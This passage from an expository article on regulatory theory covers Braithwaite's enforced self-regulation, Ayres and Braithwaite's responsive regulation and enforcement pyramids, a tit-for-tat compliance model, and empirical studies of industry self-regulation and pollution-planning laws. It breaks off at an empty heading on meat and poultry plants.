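Coal mines had something like the second half of the model as well. Before each shift, designated miners checked the workings for hazards and recorded violations in a book that government inspectors read. Inspectors cited the mine for recorded violations that still existed, but not for those it had corrected. This is close to the privacy that Braithwaite wanted to give companies that follow their compliance group's advice. But these miners made quick safety checks and did not audit whether the mine was following its own plans.

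Civil aviation was Braithwaite's most widespread example. Before an airline flew a new route, it proposed the flight path, the altitude of its approaches and the survival equipment to carry, and the national aviation authority approved them. In Australia, breaking these rules could bring a fine, loss of a licence or imprisonment. He also cited the crash of an Air New Zealand DC10 that hit Mount Erebus on 28 November 1979 during a sightseeing flight over Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. He blamed the crash partly on the regulator's failure to give such an unusual route special scrutiny.

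The official inquiry, Mahon's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), supports that reading only in part. According to the report, the airline's director of flight operations sent the regulator a detailed scheme that allowed aircraft on the route to descend to 2,000 feet above the terrain, and he believed the regulator had approved it. But the chief pilot, a subordinate, had agreed a quite different minimum altitude with the regulator, and the director did not learn of this until after the crash.

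*DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline* (*Press*, 1981) reported the inquiry's conclusions about that minimum, which was 16,000 feet, or 6,000 feet south of Ross Island. The airline had suggested it and the regulator had approved it, but Mahon found that it had no relation to sightseeing or to real safety needs. The airline and its pilots ignored it, and the inquiry thought them justified because flying at 1,500 feet was safe in clear weather. The dominant cause of the crash was instead that airline staff changed the computerised flight track about six hours before take-off, so that it led straight at the mountain, and nobody told the crew. A lesser cause, for which the regulator shared the blame, was that the captain never received a map with the track drawn on it.

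An airline wrote a rule for one route and government approved it, but the rule still did not fit the flights. Closer scrutiny might have caught the mismatch, but probably not a change that the airline made hours before departure. Catching that change was the job of the airline's own internal checks.

The rules on oil spills required companies that produced, stored or distributed oil to write a spill prevention plan following EPA guidelines. A professional engineer had to certify the plan, but the agency did not have to approve it and reviewed it only if oil spilled. A company that departed from its plan could face a penalty of $5,000 a day. Reviewing plans only after spills saved officials a lot of reading, but it meant they would discover that a plan was weak only after it had failed.

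A ruling against Chrysler established that government could punish a company for breaking its own specifications even when the result was still within the legal limit. To sell a new model, a carmaker gave the EPA a list of the parts and settings likely to affect emissions. The EPA tested prototypes and issued a certificate, in effect a licence to sell cars built to that description. Inspectors then found 37 Chryslers with the wrong carburettors, distributors or other parts. Chrysler argued that the certificate should cover any car that met the emission standards, but the appeal court disagreed. Tamm (1979), in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, reasoned that Congress wanted cars tested before sale, and that Chrysler's approach would let carmakers sell first and prove compliance later. The court upheld a fine of $3,700, or $100 a car. The ruling applied only to departures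 involving parts that could reasonably be expected to affect emissions.

The drug-testing laboratory was the best example of the second half of the model. In 1978, after allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that fell ill during trials, the FDA introduced rules on laboratory practice. Each laboratory had to have a quality assurance unit, which checked whether scientists followed the rules and reported its findings to management. The company committed an offence if management did not know about violations the unit had found, so managers could not protect themselves by discouraging bad news.

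The FDA originally planned to read the units' reports. Companies objected that the units would stop writing frankly, particularly since consumer groups could then get the reports from the FDA under freedom of information law. The agency gave way, and its inspectors audited how the units worked but did not routinely ask what they had found. A manager could therefore read about a violation, do nothing, and expect the FDA not to hear of it. Braithwaite designed the duty to report overruled advice to close this gap while keeping the ordinary reports private.

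### The cost of approving so many rules

If every company writes its own rules, the agency must read thousands of sets instead of writing one. Braithwaite replied that each set would be much easier to consider, because officials would not have to work out how every other industry might exploit the wording. Companies would copy large parts of their rules from one another or from a model, and junior officials could approve the routine ones. He guessed that this would offset the extra reading, and was more confident that any increase in work would be smaller than the savings on enforcement.

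Evidence from the mines partly supported Braithwaite's argument. Officials said that most approvals of roof, dust and ventilation plans took only a couple of days of staff time once the system was established. But about 90 per cent of the dust plans were standard questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in, while an innovative plan could take up to thirty days. Approval therefore took longest for the unusual plans that were supposed to justify letting firms write their own rules.

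Officials must also keep approving plans as firms revise them. MSHA's *Ventilation Plan Approval Criteria* (2025) estimated that about 215 underground coal mines submit 14 new and 760 revised ventilation plans a year, or between three and four per mine. If each took two days, reviewing them would occupy about seven officials full time. An agency can staff that for 215 mines with similar hazards. The reply is much less convincing for an economy of many thousands of dissimilar firms. Braithwaite himself suggested testing it by studying how officials approved air routes and other firm-specific rules.

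Companies would also face paperwork and delay. Braithwaite thought this burden would be modest for a reputable company, since it ought to have safety and accounting rules already.

### Capture by the companies

National campaigners are more likely to fight a weak pollution standard for the whole country than a weak permit for one factory. Splitting regulation into thousands of separate decisions could therefore leave officials dealing with companies without campaigners involved, and an agency could come to serve the firms it regulates. Braithwaite answered that local people might care more about one factory than national groups do, especially if it discharges waste where they fish. Mine safety officials told him that protests by local miners had sometimes forced the agency to reverse its approval of a roof plan.

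This works for miners, who know which mine roof they work under, have representatives, and hear about the plan from the agency. It works less well for patients who take a drug or investors who rely on a company's accounts, because they are scattered and may not know that a decision is pending. For some hazards, Braithwaite accepted the objection outright. He thought coal dust limits, for instance, should come out of a national debate that includes insurers and epidemiologists as well as mine owners and miners.

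He also considered whether junior officials could stand up to large corporations. In his experience, the officials most hostile to business tended to stay junior, while the cooperative ones reached senior posts. He cited an investigation of the FDA in support, but one agency is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Rules drafted to evade the law

A company that writes its own rules can write loopholes into them. Braithwaite expected many companies to do this successfully, because their lawyers would study the text far more closely than any official. He wrote that there could be "no satisfactory answer" to this criticism, except that business finds ways around every system of control.

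Business already influenced the rules that government wrote. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association said that the association had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, he said, and every one that did included a significant part of the association's suggestions. Given this influence, Braithwaite strongly suspected that simple rules under considerable business control would be no easier to evade than complex rules under less business control. Research on corporate crime had repeatedly found that complexity was what made convictions so difficult. He added that the question could "only be answered empirically".

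The comparison is fair, but it assumes that company rules would be simple. A company that benefits from complexity can write a complicated rulebook and call it a response to its special circumstances. The agency could send it back, but its officials would have less time to spend on it than the company's lawyers. One mining official blamed the last four major American coal disasters on "a weak plan". Braithwaite took the remark as a reason to look at a company's safety plan as a whole. But MSHA had presumably approved those plans, which suggests that an approving agency can miss serious weaknesses.

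### Constitutional limits

American courts have sometimes refused to let legislatures hand lawmaking to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed coal producers to fix prices, wages and working conditions for their industry. Braithwaite noted that much of the courts' resistance came from concern about companies being regulated by their competitors, and that courts had upheld schemes in which government kept the final say. Under his model, a company would write rules that bound only itself, and an agency would have to approve them. He also pointed out that the mine plans had operated without a constitutional challenge, and that the Clean Water Act already allowed people to be imprisoned for wilfully or negligently violating permits whose terms varied from plant to plant.

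His reply deals reasonably well with the company's role in making law, but the official's role has been challenged more recently. In its 2025 proposal, MSHA acknowledged that an approved ventilation plan has the force of law at the mine, and that people who break it can face civil and criminal liability. It then argued that its district managers had acted unlawfully when they demanded provisions that the regulations did not list. According to MSHA, the statute gave them no such power, and the Constitution reserves decisions of that weight for officials appointed in a particular way. The managers were also, in effect, making new rules without the public notice and comment that the law requires. MSHA estimated that half of the plans submitted each year needed revision because of such demands.

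The proposal would remove this power but keep the duty to submit a plan, and a second proposal would do the same for roof plans. MSHA (2026) held public hearings on both in September 2026 and took written comments until the end of the month. The agency's arguments about its own regulations do not bind the courts. If they are right, an agency could still check that a plan contains every item on a list, but it could not send the plan back because a particular mine needs more. Congress could answer much of the objection by expressly granting the power to properly appointed officials, but that would fit awkwardly with Braithwaite's plan to save money by leaving routine approvals to junior staff.

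### The moral force of law

If an act is a crime at one company and permitted at another, people may see the law as arbitrary. Braithwaite thought this would depend on whether agencies insisted on including the important absolute standards in every company's rules, and on how the legislature treated agencies that did not. He also argued that law gets most of its moral force from the stigma of conviction, and that clearer rules and better evidence would increase this stigma by producing more convictions.

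The first part describes what would have to go right. The second depends on a forecast and is hard to reconcile with his expectation that companies would handle most violations through internal discipline and that public prosecution would be rare. A few well-chosen prosecutions might still create more stigma than the existing system did, but the article gives no evidence on this.

One objection to internal discipline is that a company can punish an employee without a public hearing or a right to silence. Braithwaite said this objection "can be easily dismissed", since companies already dismiss and demote people, and his scheme would at least put their policies under a government veto. He dismissed it too quickly, because under his model the agency looks favourably on companies that discipline many violators, which gives managers a new reason to find someone to punish. He had found that drug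 companies kept one set of records that allocated blame clearly, for internal use, and another that obscured it from outsiders. A company with that much control over its records could satisfy the agency by scapegoating a junior employee. He hoped that fairer procedures for employees would accompany the scheme, but he did not make them part of it.

### A compliance group that is never fully independent

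Braithwaite conceded that no guarantees could remove every threat to the compliance group's independence. If management could not control the group through reporting lines, it would try the budget. If it lost control of the budget, it could still refuse travel, assign bad offices and reshuffle staff. But he thought that finding violations would still bring the greatest rewards as long as other compliance staff controlled promotions and money.

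Braithwaite had seen many drug companies with tough compliance groups that often won arguments against executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. Staff in these groups gained prestige and promotion by finding problems. He also thought critics overestimated how readily companies obey their chief executives. A coal company president who wants to trim the safety staff faces much the same difficulty as a university president who wants to restructure the geography department, because both need the cooperation of the people they antagonise.

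The drug companies are weaker evidence than they appear. A defective medicine drives away customers and brings lawsuits, so these companies had a commercial reason to want strict inspectors, and many had set up their groups because of it. A company whose violations harm only outsiders lacks that motive and would set up its group because the law required it.

The coal mine examiners are a better test, because the law required mines to have them. Braithwaite told doubters to go to any American coal mine and read the examiners' reports, which regularly recorded serious violations. He accepted that examiners missed or left out some things they should have reported. They also had a stronger motive than an accountant or a pollution inspector would have, because they were miners checking for dangers to themselves and their colleagues. Braithwaite called the threat of criminal liability the best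 guarantee of independence, but even in coal mining he knew of no examiner who had been prosecuted for failing to report a serious violation.

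## The 1992 revision: escalating responses and outside watchdogs

The 1982 scheme left at least two problems open. Braithwaite had not settled which rules would bind a firm that could not agree with the agency, and he gave outsiders little power over an agency that approved weak rules. He returned to both problems in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), written with Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist. They kept most of the original scheme but made enforced self-regulation one of several strategies that a government could move between, depending on how firms behaved. Ayres and Braithwaite did not claim that it was the best of these strategies, or even desirable in most circumstances.

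### A middle step with default rules

In the 1992 version, a firm proposes its own rules to avoid harsher ones that would fit it less well. Government could still compel every firm to write rules, but Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that it could instead publish default rules, which would bind any firm without approved rules of its own.

Defaults that suit most firms spare small firms the work of drafting, while deliberately strict defaults require a firm that wants something different to come forward and justify it. Ayres and Braithwaite favoured strict defaults where the people a rule protects have little influence. An agency and a consumer group might negotiate these without the firm, which would join the talks only when it wanted to propose a replacement.

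If the default rule requires every smelter to fit a certain filter, a smelter that could remove as much sulphur more cheaply by changing its process must still pay for the filter until the agency approves its alternative. It therefore has good reason to submit a sound draft quickly, and gains nothing by stalling with weak ones. This works only if the default is strict. If the default is milder than anything the agency would approve, the smelter will never propose its own rules.

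Ayres and Braithwaite compared deciding which regulatory tasks to subcontract with a manufacturer's decision to make or buy a part, which the economist Ronald Coase had analysed in 1937. They called writing rules the legislative task, checking compliance the executive task and punishing breaches the judicial task, and argued that which tasks to subcontract would depend on an industry's structure and past performance. For nursing homes, they thought government inspectors should keep checking compliance, because small homes struggle to find independent experts and an inspector who visits many homes can carry good ideas from one to the next.

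In a more unusual arrangement, infant formula companies in the 1980s wrote the rules for marketing their product. Campaigners in effect approved the rules and enforced them through bad publicity and boycotts, because no international agency existed to do so.

Governments may delegate for the worse reason that they have run out of money. If firms do the checking, the government no longer has to pay for it, even when its own inspectors could have done the same work for less.

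Co-regulation is also a middle step, but it gives a whole industry one code. An Australian supermarket chain with an unusual checkout system would have to persuade the retailers' association to change the common checkout code. Under enforced self-regulation, the chain could propose its own rule to the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite called their proposal the more radical of the two because the state would negotiate with each firm and then enforce that firm's own rules against it.

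### Two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid to guide an agency in deciding when to persuade and when to punish. The agency starts with persuasion and responds more severely if a firm does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite chose a pyramid because they expected most of an agency's work to stay at the bottom. A second pyramid shows how government can change its strategy towards an entire industry. The table gives their examples of both, from the bottom up. The steps in one column do not correspond to those in the other.

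| Penalties for one firm | Strategies for a whole industry |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Self-regulation |
| Warning letter | Enforced self-regulation |
| Civil fine | Command-and-control, with punishment at the agency's discretion |
| Criminal prosecution | Command-and-control, with automatic punishment |
| Shutdown or suspension of licence | |
| Permanent loss of licence | |

The intermediate steps matter because firms may not believe a threat that is too drastic. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't plausibly use it over a minor breach, so very harsh laws may rarely be enforced. Intermediate penalties also help with firms that treat enforcement as a negotiation. Such a firm can delay the cost of complying while it haggles, and may win concessions. It loses this advantage if penalties and inspections increase while it holds out.

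The second pyramid applies to a whole industry. If voluntary self-regulation fails, government can impose enforced self-regulation and, if that also fails, detailed rules. This gives trade associations a motive to discipline members whose misconduct might bring stricter regulation on everyone.

Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that an agency with a more severe top penalty would need to punish less often. They called such agencies "benign big guns". A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, including the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks. But the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it does not show whether these powers went unused because firms were frightened into obedience or because the agencies were too timid to act.

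### The game between firm and agency

The political scientist John Scholz had shown in 1984 that starting with persuasion could work even on firms that care only about money, provided they deal with the agency repeatedly. His example is a firm that emits sulphur. Each year the firm either complies or evades, and the agency is either cooperative or strict.

| | Agency is cooperative | Agency is strict |
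|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

A cooperative agency overlooks technical breaches, and a complying firm cuts pollution in whatever way works best. A strict agency insists on every rule, and may demand the filter named in the regulations even after the firm has installed something better.

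In a single year, evading saves the firm $1 million and strict enforcement removes 25 more tons, whatever the other side does. If each follows its own interest, the firm pays $3 million to remove 75 tons, although cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the outcome if the agency plays tit-for-tat. The agency cooperates in the first year. In each later year, it is strict if the firm evaded the rules the year before and cooperative if the firm complied, so it forgives a firm as soon as the firm reforms.

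Let the firm's yearly cost be *c* if it complies with a cooperative agency and *e* if it evades one. Let its yearly cost be *s* if it complies with a strict agency and *p* if it evades one. Let *w* be the weight the firm gives to a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. This weight is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks it may not meet the agency again.

A firm that always complies has a total cost of *c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *w*). A firm that always evades pays *e* in the first year and *p* in every later year, a total of *e* + *wp*/(1 − *w*). Complying is cheaper if

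*w* > (*c* − *e*)/(*p* − *e*).

The firm could also evade for one year and then make peace. It saves *c* − *e* at once, but complying under a strict agency the next year costs it an extra *s* − *c*. This plan is worse than steady compliance if

*w* > (*c* − *e*)/(*s* − *c*).

A firm that alternates between evading and complying makes the same trade every two years, so the second condition also covers it. Because tit-for-tat depends only on what the firm did the year before, a more complicated plan cannot do better than the best of these. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains compliance when *w* is greater than both fractions, which each equal one half with Scholz's figures.

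The agency also has to be patient. If it turns strict on a complying firm, it gains 25 tons that year. But if the firm also plays tit-for-tat, it responds by evading the next year, and the agency must accept 50 tons instead of 100 to restore cooperation.

In an invented case, a chemical plant dealing with a cooperative agency pays $60,000 a year if it complies and $40,000 if it evades. Under a strict agency, it pays $100,000 if it complies and $90,000 if it evades. The first fraction is 20/50, or 0.4, and the second is 20/40, or 0.5, so *w* has to exceed 0.5. The table shows the plant's total cost over all years, with future costs discounted using *w*.

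| Plan | Total if *w* is 0.8 | Total if *w* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $300,000 | $86,000 |
| Always evade | $400,000 | $79,000 |
| Alternate, starting with evasion | $333,000 | $77,000 |

Complying is the plant's best option at a weight of 0.8 and its worst at 0.3. A plant about to close, or a trader passing once through a foreign customs post, has a weight close to zero, so persuasion will fail with either if it cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this, but thought prosecuting every one-off offender would cost too much unless the offence was serious.

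The result also assumes that the agency can tell whether the firm has cheated. Evading for one year saves the plant $20,000 now and costs it an extra $40,000 next year. With a weight of 0.8, the later cost is worth $32,000 today, so complying is cheaper. But if the agency notices only half of all evasion, the expected cost falls to $16,000 and cheating pays. A firm also has less reason to comply if the agency may wrongly suspect it and treat it strictly anyway.

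The threat of strictness must also be credible. If politicians or the courts always block the heavier penalties, evading a strict agency might cost the plant only $55,000 a year. At a weight of 0.8, permanent evasion would then cost $260,000 in total, less than the $300,000 for complying. An enforcement pyramid is meant to prevent this by making each further year of defiance more expensive, but an agency without political support may be unable to escalate to the heavier penalties.

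Some firms break rules without weighing the consequences. Government inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented instructions so much that they let the authorities close their homes rather than comply. Fines can't deter such owners, which is one reason the pyramid ends with the loss of a licence. Other firms break rules through incompetence and need advice more than punishment.

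Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes suggested another reason to begin with persuasion. Many managers agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted, saying that the law required them or that they were good for the residents. Treating such people as cheats can destroy the goodwill that made them comply. The same manager could be conscientious one month and interested only in money the next. An inspector could therefore rarely tell in advance which approach a home deserved, but tit-for-tat doesn't require the inspector to know. However, managers may have wanted to make a good impression on a visiting researcher, and Braithwaite's data did not show how common each motive was.

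### Tripartism as an answer to capture

The conditions that help firms and agencies cooperate can also lead to capture. Inspectors who see the same managers every year may learn to trust them, but may also become their friends or take regular bribes. Agencies often rotate their staff to prevent this, which breaks up the relationships that tit-for-tat depends on.

Ayres and Braithwaite modelled capture as a change in what the agency values. In an example with invented scores, each side gets 4 for exploiting the other, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if they fight and 1 for being exploited. When a firm cheats, an honest agency gets 2 by punishing it and 1 by letting it off. If the agency instead gives a weight of *a* to the firm's score and 1 − *a* to its own, letting the firm off is worth 4*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 3*a*. Punishing it is still worth 2, so the agency prefers to tolerate cheating once *a*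 exceeds one third.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful, however. An agency that cares about a firm's costs is less likely to demand an unnecessary filter once the firm has cut its pollution. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted agencies to keep this sympathy without tolerating cheating.

Their solution was tripartism, which brings a public interest group into regulation alongside the firm and the agency. The group sees everything the agency sees, has a seat when the agency and the firm negotiate, and can sue or prosecute the firm if the agency will not. A firm that wants to get away with cheating must then win over both the group and the agency. If three groups have these rights and each is as hard to win over as the agency, capture becomes four times as hard. Rivals can also try to replace a group's leaders, or the group itself, if it becomes too friendly with the firm.

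Tripartism would strengthen the weak public comment stage in the 1982 version of enforced self-regulation. Public interest groups would also learn when a company's management had overruled its compliance group, whereas in the original scheme only the agency would. Where feasible, they would have representatives in the compliance group.

Ayres and Braithwaite deliberately chose nursing homes as a hard case. Residents are often poor, ill and afraid to complain, and 38 per cent of those in the United States were physically restrained. Under tripartism, residents would elect a council, which inspectors would treat as a more important source of information than the home's medical records. The council would attend the meeting at the end of an inspection and help decide how the home should correct its failings. It could also take the home to court, and the state would pay for advocacy groups to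 provide lawyers.

If the parties agreed on a plan to stop food from arriving cold, for instance, the residents could check it at every meal, while the inspector might not return for a year. The example concerns the enforcement of government standards and does not show that residents could judge a home's proposed rules. The authors acknowledged that the arrangement might be politically impossible or might fail if tried.

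Critics might fear that campaigners would prefer dramatic conflict to workable compromise. In a study of 34 American states, Scholz found that safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that groups act most aggressively when agencies exclude them, because they can then only attack in public. They thought weak groups were a greater danger than zealous ones. In one American scheme with joint safety committees, workers and managers usually agreed, but when they did not, some managers simply announced the decision.

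### Tests of responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that much of their argument still needed testing. Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested it directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. They measured how businesses perceived an agency's reactions to them during an investigation, and found little evidence that the agency had played tit-for-tat. Where it had, they found slight evidence that businesses behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. They also tested a "restorative justice" version of the theory, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. This approach had clearer effects on attitudes, but not on behaviour.

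Defenders can fairly reply that a strategy the agency hardly used has not been shown to be ineffective. But if agencies rarely manage to respond in this way, the theory is less useful as practical advice. The measure also relied on what businesses noticed, so it may have missed cases where an agency responded to their conduct without their realising it.

A companion article, *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), is more favourable. It uses a survey about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission that 999 large Australian businesses answered in 2004 and 2005. Allan Fels, who had recently retired as the commission's chair, had publicised enforcement so aggressively that critics called it "trial by media". Some businesses saw the commission as a threat, others did not, and a third group, a minority, saw it as both strong and fair.

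Businesses that found the commission threatening managed compliance somewhat better. Those that thought it strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes. This fits the theory's claim that toughness and fairness work best together, though businesses with good compliance may simply have had more pleasant dealings with the regulator. Parker and Nielsen thought that a business's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the commission.

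Inspectors can struggle to apply the strategy consistently. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed Dutch inspectors. Different inspectors took different approaches to similar cases, and businesses tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. The second finding is a particular problem for tit-for-tat, because a firm that mistakes a friendly warning for an attack may retaliate against an agency that was trying to cooperate.

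Inspectors' discretion can also lead to favouritism. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), part of a research review from Victoria University of Wellington, concluded that inspectors need written guidance, training or both. Ayres and Braithwaite had anticipated the danger. Besides tripartism, they wanted firms to be able to appeal to independent courts, and wanted legislation to limit the penalties an agency could impose for each offence. These safeguards may restrain an agency that punishes too harshly, but two inspectors can still treat similar firms differently within the legal limits.

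Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argued that an agency should respond not only to a firm's attitude but also to how the firm operates and understands the world, the agency's own institutional setting and performance, how different regulatory tools work, and how all of these change. In their working paper, which drew on research into enforcement at Britain's environment department, they pointed out that regulators may have unclear objectives and limited legal powers, and that several agencies may share enforcement and struggle to coordinate. A firm that faces three agencies is in a much more complicated game than the one Scholz described, and possibly none of the three controls the whole pyramid. Their proposal mostly adds to the theory rather than rejecting it, but an agency that followed all of it would need far more information than tit-for-tat requires.

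Governments had widely adopted responsive regulation by 2020, but Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) reported that nobody yet knew whether it worked better on average than the alternatives, or in which circumstances it worked best.

### Meta-regulation and management-based regulation

Later scholars kept the idea that government should make firms govern themselves, but often dropped the approval and punishment that made Braithwaite's version strict. In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker described meta-regulation, the regulation of self-regulation. Under this approach, government holds a company to account for how well it governs itself, judging its internal system as well as individual violations.

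Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, treated meta-regulation and self-regulation as separate alternatives to command-and-control. Only meta-regulation involves a deliberate effort from outside the firm. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defined it as deliberate efforts to induce firms to create their own internal regulations. An agency that offered fewer inspections to companies with good compliance systems would fit that definition, even if it didn't require anyone to write rules. Enforced self-regulation is a particularly demanding kind of meta-regulation because it makes rule-writing compulsory and adds approval and punishment.

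Cary Coglianese noted that people sometimes use "management-based regulation" as another name for the same thing. The term also has a narrower meaning, which he and David Lazer developed in 2003. It covers rules that require a firm to plan and manage its risks without prescribing the measures it must take. For example, a government worried about bacteria in cooked meat could tell factories how long to cook the meat, or limit the bacteria in the finished product. Under management-based regulation, it would instead require each factory to work out where contamination might occur and plan how to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer thought this most useful where firms differ greatly and government cannot easily measure the results it wants.

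Management-based regulation does not have to require a regulator to approve a firm's plan. The American oil spill plans fit the definition, although the EPA did not have to approve them. Coal mine roof plans also fit, but they needed approval, which brings them closer to enforced self-regulation. Some statutes directly penalise a firm for ignoring its own plan, while others only require it to have one.

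The looser definitions make failures harder to interpret. Fiona Simon criticised meta-regulation in a book based on a case study of Australian electricity regulation. Coglianese replied that the regulators in the case were "passive, defensive, and weak", so the case was an example of a government abandoning its job and provided little evidence about meta-regulation. His objection is reasonable if the regulators never seriously tried to shape what the companies did. But if supporters can reclassify every failure as neglect by the government, no evidence could count against meta-regulation. Enforced self-regulation is easier to test because Braithwaite specified what the agency must do.

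## What studies of factories, food firms, railways and mines found

Researchers have studied parts of Braithwaite's model in several industries, but no scheme they examined had all eight elements. The American chemical industry provides a baseline, because its companies set their own targets with no law requiring it and no penalty for missing them.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

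In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

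The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

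King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

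King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government, because some chemicals are much more poisonous than others. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the facility by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

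Companies that joined at the start were dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry. Their scores then improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of non-members, a small difference equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. After 1990, the average non-member's annual rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2.

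The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox did not measure accidents or workers' injuries, which some of the codes were meant to reduce.

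The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to companies outside it. If so, a comparison of members with non-members would miss part of its benefit.

Members had a reason to do little. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this as a collective action problem. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, explained that the problem arises because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, not just the company responsible. A company that joined and changed nothing still benefited from the programme's good name, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed normal practice.

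The American nuclear industry had a stronger version of self-regulation. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected its own members, and twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then did its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown. This resembles Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice, though no law required the institute to report. King and Lenox cited research by Joseph Rees that credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. They also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator's power was not its only advantage.

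The chemical association later required outside verification of its members' management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He also wrote that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and to be backed by some threat from government or campaigners. The 2000 study's data end in 1996, so it can't show whether verification reduced pollution.

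### Laws that required a plan

Fourteen American states provided a test of compulsion when they passed laws in the 1990s requiring factories to plan how to use or release smaller amounts of toxic material. Factories could choose their own measures, which made the laws a form of management-based regulation. As in Braithwaite's model, factories had a duty to write, but in Massachusetts at least, they could ignore their plans without breaking the law.

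Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in these states with those elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reported an earlier version of the analysis, in which plants under the laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

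It is hard to tell from that figure whether the laws reduced harm. Bennear counted pounds, so a plant that replaced a large amount of a mild solvent with a small amount of something more poisonous would appear to have improved. A few very large plants can also account for much of an average. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, such as having more active campaigners. Following the same plants over time removes the effect of such differences only if they stay constant.

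*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* also found a moderate reduction. It used data on nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated the reduction from state pollution prevention programmes at 11 to 15 per cent. It covered voluntary programmes as well as ones that required paperwork, so it does not repeat Bennear's test, but it suggests that even weak requirements can have some effect.

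Both results rely on factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory may report releases it used to leave out if it expects a check, but understate them if it expects attention without one. If planning laws brought more attention without more checking, some of the apparent reduction could be underreporting.

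A law can reduce pollution by requiring a plan that nobody has to carry out. Coglianese and Nash explain this by the cost of looking for improvements. Suppose an engineer would charge a paint factory $20,000 to study its use of solvents, with a one in four chance of finding a change that saves $60,000. The expected saving is only $15,000, so the manager does not commission the study. If the law requires the study, the manager has to pay for it anyway, and will adopt any money-saving change the engineer finds.

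One in four such factories would typically find the saving. Together, the four would spend $80,000 to save $60,000, so the law would be worthwhile only if the reduction in pollution was worth more than $20,000. The law would also do nothing to make factories adopt a cleaner process that cost more than it saved. Many participants at the Harvard conference on which Coglianese and Nash based their article thought the largest environmental improvements required heavy investment, and doubted that planning requirements alone would lead to that investment.

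### Hazard plans in meat and poultry plants

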